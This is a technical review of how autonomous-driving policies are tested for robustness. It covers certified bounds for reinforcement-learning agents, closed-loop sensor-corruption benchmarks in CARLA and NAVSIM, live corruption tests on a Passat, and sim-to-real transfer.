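The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes one common goal of an attack as finding the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.04, the smallest such change is at most 0.04, but a better attack might need only 0.01. Certification can provide a lower bound. If it proves that no change below 0.005 can alter the output, the smallest change that does so lies between 0.005 and 0.04.

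Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a simulated vehicle that moves at 1 m/s and has to avoid one other moving agent. Its DQN policy chooses among 11 headings, and the network has two layers of 64 units. (They call their method CARRL, but it is unrelated to Wei and colleagues' CARRL.)

The method assumes that the observed position of the other agent may be wrong by up to ε. It gives the network a range instead of a single number and calculates the range of values each unit can produce. Suppose a unit calculates 3x − 2 and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x is between 0.6 and 0.8, the result is between −0.2 and 0.4, so the output is between 0 and 0.4. For a unit like this, whose result can be negative or positive, the method encloses all the possible outputs between two parallel straight lines. This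 loses some precision but makes the calculation fast. At the last layer, the method produces a guaranteed minimum for each action's estimated return.

| Action | Estimated return | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Turn 12° left | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, an ordinary DQN policy goes straight because 0.8 is the higher estimate, while the certified policy turns left because 0.4 is the higher minimum. When Lütjens and colleagues raised ε in their experiments, collisions under noise and attacks became rarer. But when ε was above about 0.1, the vehicle kept so far away from the other agent that it never reached its goal. Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time use.

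The guarantee covers only the network's estimate of the return. If the network overestimates the return from a dangerous manoeuvre, the guaranteed minimum will be too high as well. Lütjens and colleagues assume that the estimates are correct, but they believe this assumption fails at large ε, where the range includes situations unlike those in training.

### Guarantees for a whole drive

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certified the return of a whole episode. Besides Atari games and a pole-balancing task, they used a variant of highway-v0 with the same 25 inputs and five actions. In one of their methods, the policy drives 10,000 episodes with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its observations. For an attack of at most ε at each of H steps, in the Euclidean norm, the median return is then at least as high as this percentile of the noisy returns:

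p′ = Φ(−ε√H/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.05, an episode of 30 steps and σ = 0.5, p′ is 29%. If 29% of the noisy episodes returned less than 15 points, the median under attack can't be below 15. With σ = 0.1, p′ is only 0.3%, so the guarantee would be close to the worst return in the 10,000 episodes. A useful guarantee therefore requires noise about ten times as large as the attack, and the policy has to drive with this noise in actual use.

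This guarantee does not hold against an attacker who adapts to the noise during the drive. According to *Breaking the Barrier* (2024), later work called Policy Smoothing showed that guarantees for ordinary classifiers don't carry over directly to reinforcement learning and gave a different proof for the return.

Another method from Wu and colleagues gives a minimum return that holds, with high statistical confidence, under any attack within the budget. It works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, then follows every resulting sequence to find the lowest return. With five actions, there are up to 9.8 million sequences over ten steps and about 10²¹ over 30. The team limited the highway test to ten steps. Across all their environments, the search took between a few hours and five days. The result holds only for a single starting situation in a simulator that always responds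 to an action the same way.

For two of the highway policies, the team found a clear gap between the certified minimum return and the return under PGD when σ was large. They could not tell whether the attack was too weak or the certified minimum too low. Even a tight minimum rules out collisions only if it is higher than the return of any possible episode with a collision.

Later researchers have worked on both the policies and the measure. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to keep their expected return above a set level under larger attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies an exponential function of the return instead of the average return, which can give bad outcomes more weight.

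### A parking policy checked with Marabou

Formal verification software can also check whether a network ever produces a forbidden output. Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, used one such program, Marabou, to check a policy that parks an Audi in CARLA. The policy receives 61 LiDAR distances from each of the last five frames, along with some signals from the car, and controls throttle, brake, steering and reverse. It parks successfully in 96% of attempts.

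The user gives Marabou a set of inputs and a set of outputs. Marabou either proves that no input in the first set leads to an output in the second, or returns an input that does. Bellotti and colleagues took three moments from successful parking attempts and defined two dangerous outputs for each. For instance, with cars on both sides of the parking space, the policy must not accelerate hard while steering sharply left. Marabou found that none of the six outputs occurred.

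Each input set in that check contained only one recorded observation. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so running it once would have answered the same question. The team then added random noise to the LiDAR distances and repeated the check 1,000 times at each noise level. In one scenario, 11% of the checks found the dangerous output. This is testing with random samples, whereas a proof would have to cover every combination of the 305 distances within a stated range. Bellotti and colleagues leave checks over input ranges to future work.

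With heavy noise, the car often stayed where it was, and dangerous outputs became less frequent again. The team suggests that the policy had learned to move only when it was safe. But heavy noise also pushed the distances outside the range used in training, where the network may just happen to output a low throttle. Standing still is safe in an empty car park but may not be when the car is halfway out of a space.

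### Proving a limit for fog

An ε range around a camera image is a poor description of bad weather. A range wide enough to include a night-time version of the image would also include countless images that no camera could produce. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used a much narrower set. At each of 133 positions on a CARLA road, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, and defined every image in between as

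x(s) = clear image + s × (foggy image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1

The verifier then handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. On one graphics card, it calculated in minutes how far the steering could drift at any s, for networks with up to 101,888 units. These networks learned to steer by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, but the method needs only the trained weights.

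To decide how much drift is dangerous, the team converted it into a distance. A car with wheelbase L at speed v that holds a steering error Δδ for T seconds moves sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Their car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side and drove at 32 km/h. They used a limit of 0.84 degrees of steering, which corresponds to an error lasting about 1.85 seconds. They chose T to fit simulated drives on one road, then applied it unchanged to a second.

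Ghalan and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that checking only the rendered conditions can pass a policy whose worst steering error occurs at a strength between those rendered. A half-and-half blend of a clear and a foggy image may not match what a camera records in light fog. The team had first tried a physical formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the rendered fog. The proof covers only the 133 rendered views, so a car that drifts to one side will receive images from unchecked positions.

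## Degrading the sensors while the system drives in simulation

To test perception and driving together, researchers let the complete system drive in a simulator and damage its camera images or laser scans as it goes. Each step of the test works like this:

1. The simulator generates what the car's sensors would record from its current position.
2. The test software adds a corruption, such as mud on the lens.
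3. The driving system receives the damaged data and chooses an action.
4. The simulator moves the car and the other traffic, and the next step starts from the new position.

Small errors can then add up. Suppose the mud hides a lane marking and the car drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. After five seconds it is half a metre off centre, and the camera records the road from that position.

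### CARLA and its routes

The usual simulator is CARLA, an open-source program that runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 4. It provides towns, traffic, weather and simulated cameras, LiDAR and radar. A server calculates the physics and renders the images, while a separate program receives the sensor data and sends back driving commands. A tester can corrupt the sensor data as it passes between them without changing either program.

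*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined about 100 papers that used CARLA. More than 80% used model-free methods such as DQN, PPO and SAC, which learn by trial and error without learning to predict how the world responds. The most common measures were success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score. These measure robustness only if researchers repeat the drives with damaged inputs.

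Recent work often uses two sets of CARLA routes. Longest6 has 36 routes in six towns, with an average length of 1.5 kilometres, and longest6 v2 puts 5 to 21 dangerous situations on each route. Bench2Drive has 220 routes that average 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation.

### The driving score

CARLA's main measure multiplies two numbers:

driving score = route completion × infraction factor

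Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction factor starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Suppose a collision multiplies it by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that covers 80% of its route, hits another vehicle once and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. A car that drives a third of the route without an infraction and then stops permanently scores about 33.3.

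Scores are also lower on longer routes because the driver has more chances to commit an offence. A driver with one collision per kilometre would lose 40% of its score on a one-kilometre route and 64% on a two-kilometre route. Scores from Bench2Drive and longest6 are therefore not comparable.

### NAVSIM's short simulated drives

NAVSIM uses real recordings instead of an artificial town. The planner receives camera images from a recorded scene and returns a path for the next few seconds, and the software simulates the car following it. In version 2, the score combines nine checks, including collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, progress and comfort.

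Version 2 also has a harder, two-stage test, described in *PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026). The first stage uses real images. The second uses synthetic images of deliberately altered situations to test whether the planner can cope when the scene differs from the recording.

This makes NAVSIM partly closed-loop. The planner has to handle situations the human driver never got into, but it receives no new images while the car follows a path. The drives are also too short for many small errors to add up.

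### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Many earlier reinforcement-learning systems received perfect positions or maps from the simulator, but newer ones drive from images. Their developers first train a large model to imitate expert drivers, then improve it with reinforcement learning.

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *CLEAR* at Qualcomm, a chipmaker and one of the companies now training driving models by reinforcement learning. They started with vision-language-action models, which produce a driving path from a camera image and text. After training on about 3.1 million examples of expert driving, the model proposes a path and a speed. A small added network then learns to adjust the speed and shift the path sideways at four points ahead of the car. It trained for about six days in 64 simultaneous copies of CARLA, with a reward based on route completion and infractions.

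The results on longest6 v2 for two versions of the model are:

| Model and training | Driving score | Routes completed successfully | Average route completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, imitation only | 13.1 | 0% | 19.6% |
| InternVL2, with reinforcement learning | 37.4 | 25% | 41.9% |
| InternVL3, imitation only | 18.4 | 0% | 21.2% |
| InternVL3, with reinforcement learning | 39.9 | 25% | 47.2% |

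A success rate of 25% is nine routes out of 36, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 42%. The improvement is clear despite the wide interval, but it took a lot of training. After 10 million training samples, the InternVL3 model still completed no routes, and its driving score was 12.7, lower than before reinforcement learning. It completed five routes after 40 million samples and nine after 100 million. Shi and colleagues also increased the batch size each time, so the results don't separate the effect of more training from that of larger batches.

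The gain almost disappears on Bench2Drive, where the InternVL2 model succeeded on 67.3% of the routes with imitation alone and 68.2% with reinforcement learning, a difference of about two routes in 220. A model that handled each dangerous situation at either rate would get through ten in a row only about 2% of the time. This is consistent with the imitation-only model failing every long route, but the model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded on 25% of them. Reinforcement learning must therefore have improved something that the short routes hardly test, such as driving for a long time in fast traffic.

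Shi and colleagues report no test of CLEAR with corrupted or attacked inputs. Such a test would be particularly informative because, during reinforcement learning, they froze the part of the model that processes images. Reinforcement learning can't have made that part better at interpreting a foggy image, though it may have taught the model to drive more carefully when the image is unclear.

### From planning errors to crashes

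*RobustE2E* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how damaged inputs affect complete driving models. Its main tests were open-loop, on recorded scenes from nuScenes. It applied six attacks and 17 corruptions to two models, UniAD and ST-P3, and measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's. The average error rose from 1.08 to 1.72 metres for UniAD and from 1.58 to 2.88 metres for ST-P3, so UniAD remained the more accurate of the two.

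In the same experiments, damage to one module was a poor guide to damage to the driving. Noise designed to mislead individual modules of UniAD raised the error in predicting other vehicles' movements by 2.32 metres on average. Noise designed to mislead the planner raised that error by only 0.19 metres, but it made the planned path worse than the first kind of noise did.

The closed-loop test ran ST-P3 in one CARLA town and added noise calculated in advance on nuScenes images. The driving score fell from 88.2 to 29.5, averaged over six experiments. In one of them, the car swerved into an oncoming vehicle. UniAD was not tested, so there is no closed-loop ranking to compare.

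The team concluded that a complete driving system amplifies the weaknesses of its model. Their results don't establish this, because a planning error in metres and a driving score don't change in the same way. With the penalty of 0.6 assumed above, two collisions would cut a perfect score by 64%. The noise was also strong. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, its limit of 0.2 allows every pixel to change by up to 51 of 255 brightness steps. Driving the same routes with random noise of that size would show how much of the loss was due to the design of the attack.

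### When the ranking changes

Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, found a much larger change in ranking. Their test was also open-loop and used nuScenes, with 5,689 frames for each corruption. They compared UniAD and VAD, which have no language model, with several systems built on vision-language models. RoboDriveVLM is their own system and also uses LiDAR and radar. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that would cause a collision, averaged over three severity levels:

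| Model | Clean | Dark | Fog | Snow | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| DriveVLM | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| OpenEMMA | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

UniAD has the lowest collision rate on clean data but the highest under motion blur, where it is nine times its clean rate. (The paper's text attributes this increase to extreme weather, but its table lists it under motion.) Choosing a model by its clean score would therefore have selected the one with the most collisions under motion blur. However, UniAD's lead on clean data was only 0.01 percentage points, which is less than one frame in 5,689.

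Liao and colleagues conclude that models with a language component are more robust to damaged sensors, but the design of the test may explain part of this result. DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the previous two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives five seconds of speed and curvature with a single image. In a recording, this history comes from a human who could see the road clearly, and continuing it is often a good plan for the next three seconds. OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changes under any corruption, as one would expect if the model makes little use of its camera. A tester could check this by replacing the image with a black one. In a closed-loop test, the history would come from the model's own driving, so it would include the model's earlier mistakes.

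The team also damaged the text instructions that these models receive. Deleting words at random raised RoboDriveVLM's collision rate from 0.14% to 0.63%. When an attacker added malicious text, the rate fell to 0.10%, but only because it excludes the 2,916 frames, about half of the test, in which the model produced no usable path.

To correct for this, Liao and colleagues divide the corrupted collision rate by the clean one and multiply the result by 1 plus the share of unusable outputs. RoboDriveVLM then scores about 101% under malicious text, where 100% means no change. That penalty is far too small for a car that receives no path half the time. On the road, the outcome would depend on what the car does without a path, which only a closed-loop test can measure.

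### Mud on the lens

Yeon and colleagues tested dirty lenses on NAVSIM's two-stage benchmark, so their test was partly closed-loop. They used transparent dirt overlays captured with a real camera rather than drawn with a formula. They compared an existing planner, GTRS-Dense, with and without PriorEye, which supplies Google Street View pictures of the road ahead that aren't affected by dirt on the car's own camera.

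| Lens | GTRS-Dense | With PriorEye |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

The version with PriorEye scores higher in every row, and its lead grows from 3.7 points with a clean lens to 11.8 with heavy mud. Frost lowers both versions' scores by just over ten points, so PriorEye provides no extra protection against frost beyond its higher clean score.

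Street View can show a stop sign that mud is hiding, but not a pedestrian who is crossing now. The second-stage results with a clean lens suggest that this limitation matters: PriorEye raised the progress score from 68.8 to 77.1, but the collision-avoidance score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.5. The comparison gives only total scores for dirty lenses, so the improvement in heavy mud could come from following the road better rather than from hitting fewer things.

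Street pictures can also be wrong. When the team replaced them with pictures from 500 metres away, the score with a clean lens fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still just above the planner without PriorEye. Wrong pictures might do more harm when the lens is muddy, because the planner would depend on them more.

### A failing camera, a failing LiDAR or both

The most direct test of driving with faulty sensors is in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The test was fully closed-loop and used the 36 original longest6 routes. For each route, the team randomly drew one of eight camera faults and one of five LiDAR faults, then applied the camera fault, the LiDAR fault or both to every frame of the drive.

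Many sensor faults affect only part of the view. A splash of mud may cover one corner of the image, and a car that ignores the whole camera because of it can no longer see traffic lights. Tao and colleagues' system, VG-SAF, estimates an unreliability V for each region of the image and the scan, and multiplies the information from that region by

exp(−η · V)

where η is a positive number that the system learns. If η · V is 0.1, the region keeps 90% of its weight, and if it is 3, the region keeps 5%. A second step shifts weight from the less reliable sensor to the other one. The system learns to estimate V from simulated faults, for which the software knows exactly where the damage is and how severe it is.

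These are the driving scores, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Camera faulty | LiDAR faulty | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty sensor | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors with equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF beats TransFuser, an established model that combines camera and LiDAR, by 8.5 to 13.7 points. The three fusion models rank in the same order in every column. But the comparison includes no drives with both sensors intact, so it doesn't establish whether the faults change the ranking or how much they lower each model's score.

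The comparison also lacks an obvious competitor, a model that uses only LiDAR and so isn't affected when the camera fails. The team tested that model only with a faulty LiDAR. If it scored more than 42.6 with a working LiDAR, the best response to a broken camera would be to switch the camera off and use LiDAR alone. It might well score less, since LiDAR can't detect the colour of a traffic light.

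The test used the same kinds of fault as VG-SAF's training, though on new routes and sometimes at greater strengths. If TransFuser did not train on these faults, some of VG-SAF's lead comes from training on them. Each fault was also tested on few drives. Three runs of 36 routes make 108 drives, or about 13 for each camera fault. When both sensors are faulty, there are 40 possible combinations and fewer than three drives for each. The scores are therefore averages over many faults, and a fault that always causes a crash might not show up in them.

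With both sensors faulty, TransFuser still completed 77% of the route on average, but its infraction factor was only 0.34, so it mostly kept driving and committed offences. A car that recognised the problem and pulled over safely after a quarter of the route would score 25, about the same as TransFuser's 24.5. Pulling over is usually the right decision for a car that has lost most of its vision, but the driving score does not reward stopping. VG-SAF calculates an overall uncertainty that Tao and colleagues suggest passing to a safety controller. A useful next test would be to let the car stop when this value gets too high and count the collisions.

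### What the simulator leaves out

CARLA renders its images with a game engine, so the corruption is added to an image that is already artificial. This matters when simulating darkness, for example, because real camera images get noisier in low light. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about √N around an average of N. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons in daylight therefore varies by about 1%, while one that collects 100 at night varies by 10%. Darkening a clean daytime image by a factor of 100 leaves out this extra noise, so a model that copes with the darkened image may still fail with a real camera at night.

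The same problem affects the second stage of the NAVSIM test, which puts photographed mud on synthetic images. Only the nuScenes tests degrade real recordings exclusively, and those tests are open-loop. Testers currently have to choose between realistic images and realistic consequences of the system's driving, or run both kinds of test.

Corrupting the sensor data also changes only the tested car's input, while real snow makes the road slippery too. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 6.6 metres to stop if it can brake at 7.6 m/s², but 25 metres if snow limits it to 2 m/s². A policy could pass a test with simulated snow in its camera images and still fail to stop at a junction on a real snowy road. To include the longer stopping distance, a tester has to lower the friction in the simulator as well as add the snow.

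Other drivers slow down in fog and leave larger gaps, which makes some situations safer, but simulated traffic doesn't do this unless programmed to. *DriveE2E* makes the traffic more natural by recreating 800 real scenarios at 15 intersections in CARLA, but its replayed vehicles don't react if the tested car slows down because its camera is dirty.

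## Repeating the test on a real car

In a test on a real road, the camera, tyres and traffic are real, and only the corruption is artificial. The tester adds it to the moving car's live sensor data before the driving software receives them. Stocco's summer-school lecture *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) presents such a test, which he and his co-workers ran on a Volkswagen Passat. They used 72 corruptions of camera and LiDAR data, including some from Dong and colleagues' suite and from MultiCorrupt, and compared their effects on recorded data with those on a real drive.

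### Two systems and three levels of testing

The first system steers from camera images using a small network modelled on DAVE-2, an early design that learns to steer by imitating human drivers. The team trained it on 292,000 images from 150 drives along the street they later used for the test.

The second system, Autoware Mini, uses LiDAR and a map. It removes the points on the ground, groups the remaining points that lie close together and draws a box around each group. A planner then finds a path around the boxes. The grouping follows fixed geometric rules, so this perception stage is not learned. Its results show how detection errors affect a planner, but not how the same corruptions would affect a trained detector such as PV-RCNN.

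The team tested both systems at three levels:

- **Recorded data.** They ran each system on a 128-second recording with and without the corruption. For the camera system they calculated the mean squared difference in steering. For the LiDAR system they calculated retention, the share of the boxes found in the clean scans that the system still found in the corrupted ones.
- **Hardware-in-the-loop.** They replayed recordings on the car's own computers and timed each corruption. The camera delivers 30 images a second and the LiDAR five scans, so a corruption has to finish within 33 milliseconds for an image and 200 for a scan.
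- **Live driving.** The Passat drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre public street with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly blocked its lane. The camera and LiDAR tests each used part of this route.

The team calls the live test "vehicle-in-the-loop". In Stocco's lecture the same term means a real car that responds to simulated sensor data.

Each live test began at the highest severity, and the team tried a lower severity only if the car failed. Failures included hitting a parked car, leaving the road, and steering too much or too little in a curve. A run also failed if the steering swung so wildly at the start that the car could not set off.

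The written results refer to 42 camera corruptions, but the table lists 41. The table must be right, because 41 camera and 31 LiDAR corruptions add up to 72. Testing each camera corruption at five severity levels and each LiDAR corruption at three also gives the 298 tests on recorded data that the team reports.

### Recorded errors and live failures

Four of the corruptions show how much the two kinds of result can differ. A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine detail in an image but removes gradual changes in brightness.

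| Corruption | Recorded data | Live driving |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter (camera) | Mean squared steering error of 0.10 | Collision at the highest severity, after 96% of the route |
| Raindrops (camera) | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Finished at the highest severity |
| Uniform noise (LiDAR) | 94% of detections kept | Failed after 10% of the route |
| Thinned point cloud (LiDAR) | 74% of detections kept | Finished at the highest severity |

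The steering errors appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians. If so, the typical error was about 18 degrees with the high-pass filter and 51 degrees with raindrops. The car finished the raindrop test but strayed 1.11 metres from the reference path on average, more than in all but two of the other camera tests it completed.

The collision near the end of the route with the high-pass filter may have been bad luck, since the car apparently drove only once at each severity. With the filter, the error on recorded data was almost the same at every severity, and the car finished the route at the second-highest one. In a separate trial without any corruption, the camera system finished all three drives, but three drives are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. Ten drives with the filter and ten without would be more informative.

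The severity of the LiDAR noise is also unclear. The table lists camera results from lowest to highest severity. If the LiDAR results follow the same order, the car failed under uniform noise at the highest of three levels and passed at the middle one. In the written results, however, the failure is at "intensity 1", which would normally be the lowest. The test procedure supports the table, because the team had no reason to try a lower level after the car had passed. On this reading, six LiDAR corruptions still caused failures at all three levels.

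### How well recorded data predict a failure

The team concludes that results on recorded data are only a limited guide to live driving. The rank correlation between steering error and failure rate was 0.56 for the camera, and the correlation between lost detections and failure rate was 0.40 for the LiDAR.

A count from the table is more favourable to the recorded camera tests. Of the 36 camera corruptions fast enough for live driving, 15 stopped the car at the highest severity, and 13 of those were among the 18 with the largest average steering errors on recorded data. The recorded test missed some dangerous corruptions, including the high-pass filter, but it would have been useful for deciding what to test first.

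The same count for the LiDAR shows almost no such pattern. Nine of the ten corruptions that removed the most detections caused a failure, but so did seven of the ten that removed the fewest.

The team also compared the five worst combinations of corruption and severity on recorded data with the five worst in live driving. In the camera tests, the two lists did not overlap for either steering error or failure rate. The failure-rate mismatch is weak evidence against recorded data, because a combination driven only once can only have a failure rate of 0% or 100%. According to the table, 36 camera combinations failed, so they all tie for worst and any choice of five is arbitrary.

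### Steering spikes and vanishing cars

The team explains the camera failures by noting that the average steering error can be small even when a few brief errors are very large. If one image in 100 causes an error of one radian, about a sixth of a turn of the wheel, and the rest cause none, the mean squared error is only 0.01. In the recorded tests, 40 of the 41 camera corruptions caused at least one error larger than one radian.

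A spike in a single image may still do little harm, because the car moves only 19 centimetres before the next image and the steering takes time to respond. The corruption that caused the most jittery steering of any completed test did not stop the car. A steady error in one direction may be more dangerous, particularly in a curve.

The team reports that parked cars briefly disappeared from the LiDAR detections and then reappeared. At 20 km/h the Passat travels 1.1 metres between scans, so if a parked car disappears for three scans in a row, the Passat drives more than three metres without detecting it. The planner may start to steer back towards the parked car and then have to swerve again.

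This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the published measurements. The team reports that the system detected at least 94% of the vehicles within five metres in completed runs, but gives no figure for failed runs, where it would matter most. Retention also counts only the original boxes that survive, so it doesn't measure new, false ones. Uniform noise might create a group of stray points in the road, and the planner would steer around an obstacle that doesn't exist. Recording the false boxes along with the missing ones would show which error came first.

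Delay is another possible cause. Under two LiDAR corruptions, the detector kept 94% and 97% of its detections on recorded data, but the car still collided at every severity. Both corruptions took about 110 milliseconds per scan to compute, and the car travels 60 centimetres in that time. A third corruption took just as long without causing a failure, so delay can't be the whole explanation. The team could measure the effect of delay by delaying clean scans by the same amount.

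### Weather that takes too long to simulate

Five camera corruptions and 11 LiDAR corruptions were too slow for live driving. The slowest were two detailed snow simulations. Dong and colleagues' took 22 seconds per scan on average, and MultiCorrupt's took 36 seconds, in which the Passat would have driven 200 metres. Several rain and fog models were also too slow.

The team therefore wrote simpler versions, which ran in less than two milliseconds. The simpler rain and fog removed more detections than the slower models did, but the simpler snow was much milder. It kept 89% of detections, compared with 35% and 43% for the two detailed snow simulations, so the live snow result can't confirm or refute how those simulations affect a detector. The paper's text describes another snow model as fast enough, but the table lists an average time of 874 milliseconds and no live run for that model.

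An attacker has to meet the same deadline. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) points out that an attack is useless if it takes longer to calculate than the gap between two observations. It uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern calculated in advance that works on many observations. A tester could use such a pattern on a moving car, whereas an attack that takes 50 gradient steps for every image might be too slow.

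### Training for real mud and glare

The team also tested whether artificial corruptions can prepare a car for real ones. They made one corrupted copy of each training image, with a random corruption and severity, and continued training the steering network on the clean and corrupted images together. Then they drove the original and retrained networks three times each in five conditions:

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
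|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 finished | 3 of 3 finished |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Glare from the sun | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In bad conditions, the original network finished one of 12 drives and the retrained one finished all 12. Even with so few drives, such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This result is also better evidence than RoboDistill's scores in simulated rain, because the test used real water and mud.

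The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the corruptions. The retrained network had also trained for longer, and it stayed closer to the reference path even in normal conditions. A fair comparison would include a third network that continued training on clean images only. Twelve successes out of 12 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%.

Both networks had learned to steer on this street, although the training drives took place in autumn and the test drives in winter. The result therefore doesn't show that the retrained network could cope with mud on an unfamiliar road.

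All the live results are hard to extend to faster traffic because the car drove slowly. Braking at 7.6 m/s², a car needs two metres to stop from 20 km/h and almost 13 from 50 km/h. The street also had no junctions or pedestrian crossings, so the test provides little evidence of whether a corruption would make the car miss a pedestrian or misjudge a gap in traffic. Parked cars did make the street demanding, since a small sideways error could end in a collision.

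### What the simulators had predicted

Members of the same group had tested image corruptions a year earlier in two simulators, Udacity's and one built for the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) introduced PerturbationDrive, a software library that corrupts each image before the driving network receives it. They trained a DAVE-2 network separately in each simulator to control steering and throttle.

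For each corruption, the network drove ten roads at five severities. These are some of the success rates in per cent:

| Corruption | Udacity | Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| False colours | 24 | 82 |
| Snow | 30 | 96 |
| Higher saturation | 68 | 46 |
| Higher contrast | 90 | 52 |

Snow was almost harmless in the Donkey Car simulator but among the most damaging corruptions in the other, so a tester who had used only Donkey Car would probably have left snow until last. The two networks learned from different images, so the comparison can't show whether the simulators or the training caused the difference.

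Only zoom blur, which took 96 milliseconds, exceeded the 33-millisecond limit in this study. The simulated images had less than a fifth as many pixels as the Passat's, which helps explain why more corruptions were too slow on the real car.

Retraining on corrupted images helped here too. In Udacity's simulated fog, the success rate rose from 14% to 57%, and in rain it rose from 42% to 78%. The largest reported gain was from 5% to 85%, in dark and overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a typing error for 50%, which Stocco repeats in his lecture. The original network failed on seven roads in the dark, and the other success rates match the listed numbers of failures if there were 14 test roads, although the paper says there were 15.

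In a 2025 comparison included in Stocco's lecture, end-to-end systems failed in simulation but succeeded in the real world, while modular systems did the opposite. This suggests that a tester can't simply correct for a simulator's mistakes, because a simulator that makes one design look worse than it is can make another look better. The comparison attributes more of the failures to differences between simulated and real sensor data than to differences in how the car moves.

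Another experiment in the lecture ran the same lane-keeping design on a simulated and a real small car. The two cars produced similar ranges of steering angles but followed different paths. Most, but not all, results of the corruption tests carried over from the simulator to the real car.

### Moving a reinforcement-learning policy to a vehicle

Neither system on the Passat was trained with reinforcement learning. A policy trained that way in a simulator first has to work on a real vehicle, and Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) identify two obstacles to this in *Sim2Real-AD*. Their policy, trained in CARLA, needs a perfect overhead map of its surroundings, which a real car doesn't have. It also outputs control commands suited to CARLA's simulated car, and another vehicle responds to them differently.

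A simple formula shows how large the second problem can be. A vehicle with speed v, steering angle γ and distance L between its axles turns at a rate of

v · tan(γ) / L

At 5 m/s and a steering angle of 10 degrees, a car with a wheelbase of L = 2.9 metres turns by about 17 degrees a second, while a van with L = 3.6 metres turns by only 14. A policy that learned to steer the car would therefore take every curve too wide in the van.

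Huang and colleagues therefore had the policy output physical commands that do not depend on a particular vehicle. To draw the map that the policy observes, they labeled the pixels of a camera image with an existing network, then projected the image onto a flat road. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, first with the new commands and then with the new observations. After about 30 minutes of calibration, it drove a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy had not trained on any real driving data, but the van followed another car, avoided an obstacle and handled a stop sign.

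The projection also adds errors. A camera two metres above the road sees a point 20 metres ahead at 5.7 degrees below the horizon. If the van's nose dips by one degree under braking and the software doesn't correct for it, the point appears to be 24 metres away. Ordinary driving can therefore cause a four-metre error. If an observed value of 1 stood for 100 metres in the simulated attacks, this error is larger than the changes that made policies crash in some of them. Testers could measure such errors on the road and feed them to the policy in a simulator before trying them live in the van.

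*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the policy doesn't control the real car directly. At the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the team trained a policy to follow a path in a simple simulator, then trained a second network to predict the policy's next four seconds of driving. During the real drive, the second network controls a virtual car, and conventional controllers make the real car follow it about a tenth of a second behind. The virtual car waits for a step if the real car falls too far back, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

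The test took place on a closed 1.9-kilometre route at up to 40 km/h, twice the Passat's speed. The task was much easier in other respects, because the policy received the path as a list of points and the car located itself by precise satellite navigation. Fog would not have affected these observations. On a slippery road, the conventional controllers would have to correct the car's path, so the test is better evidence about the policy and controllers together than about the robustness of the policy.

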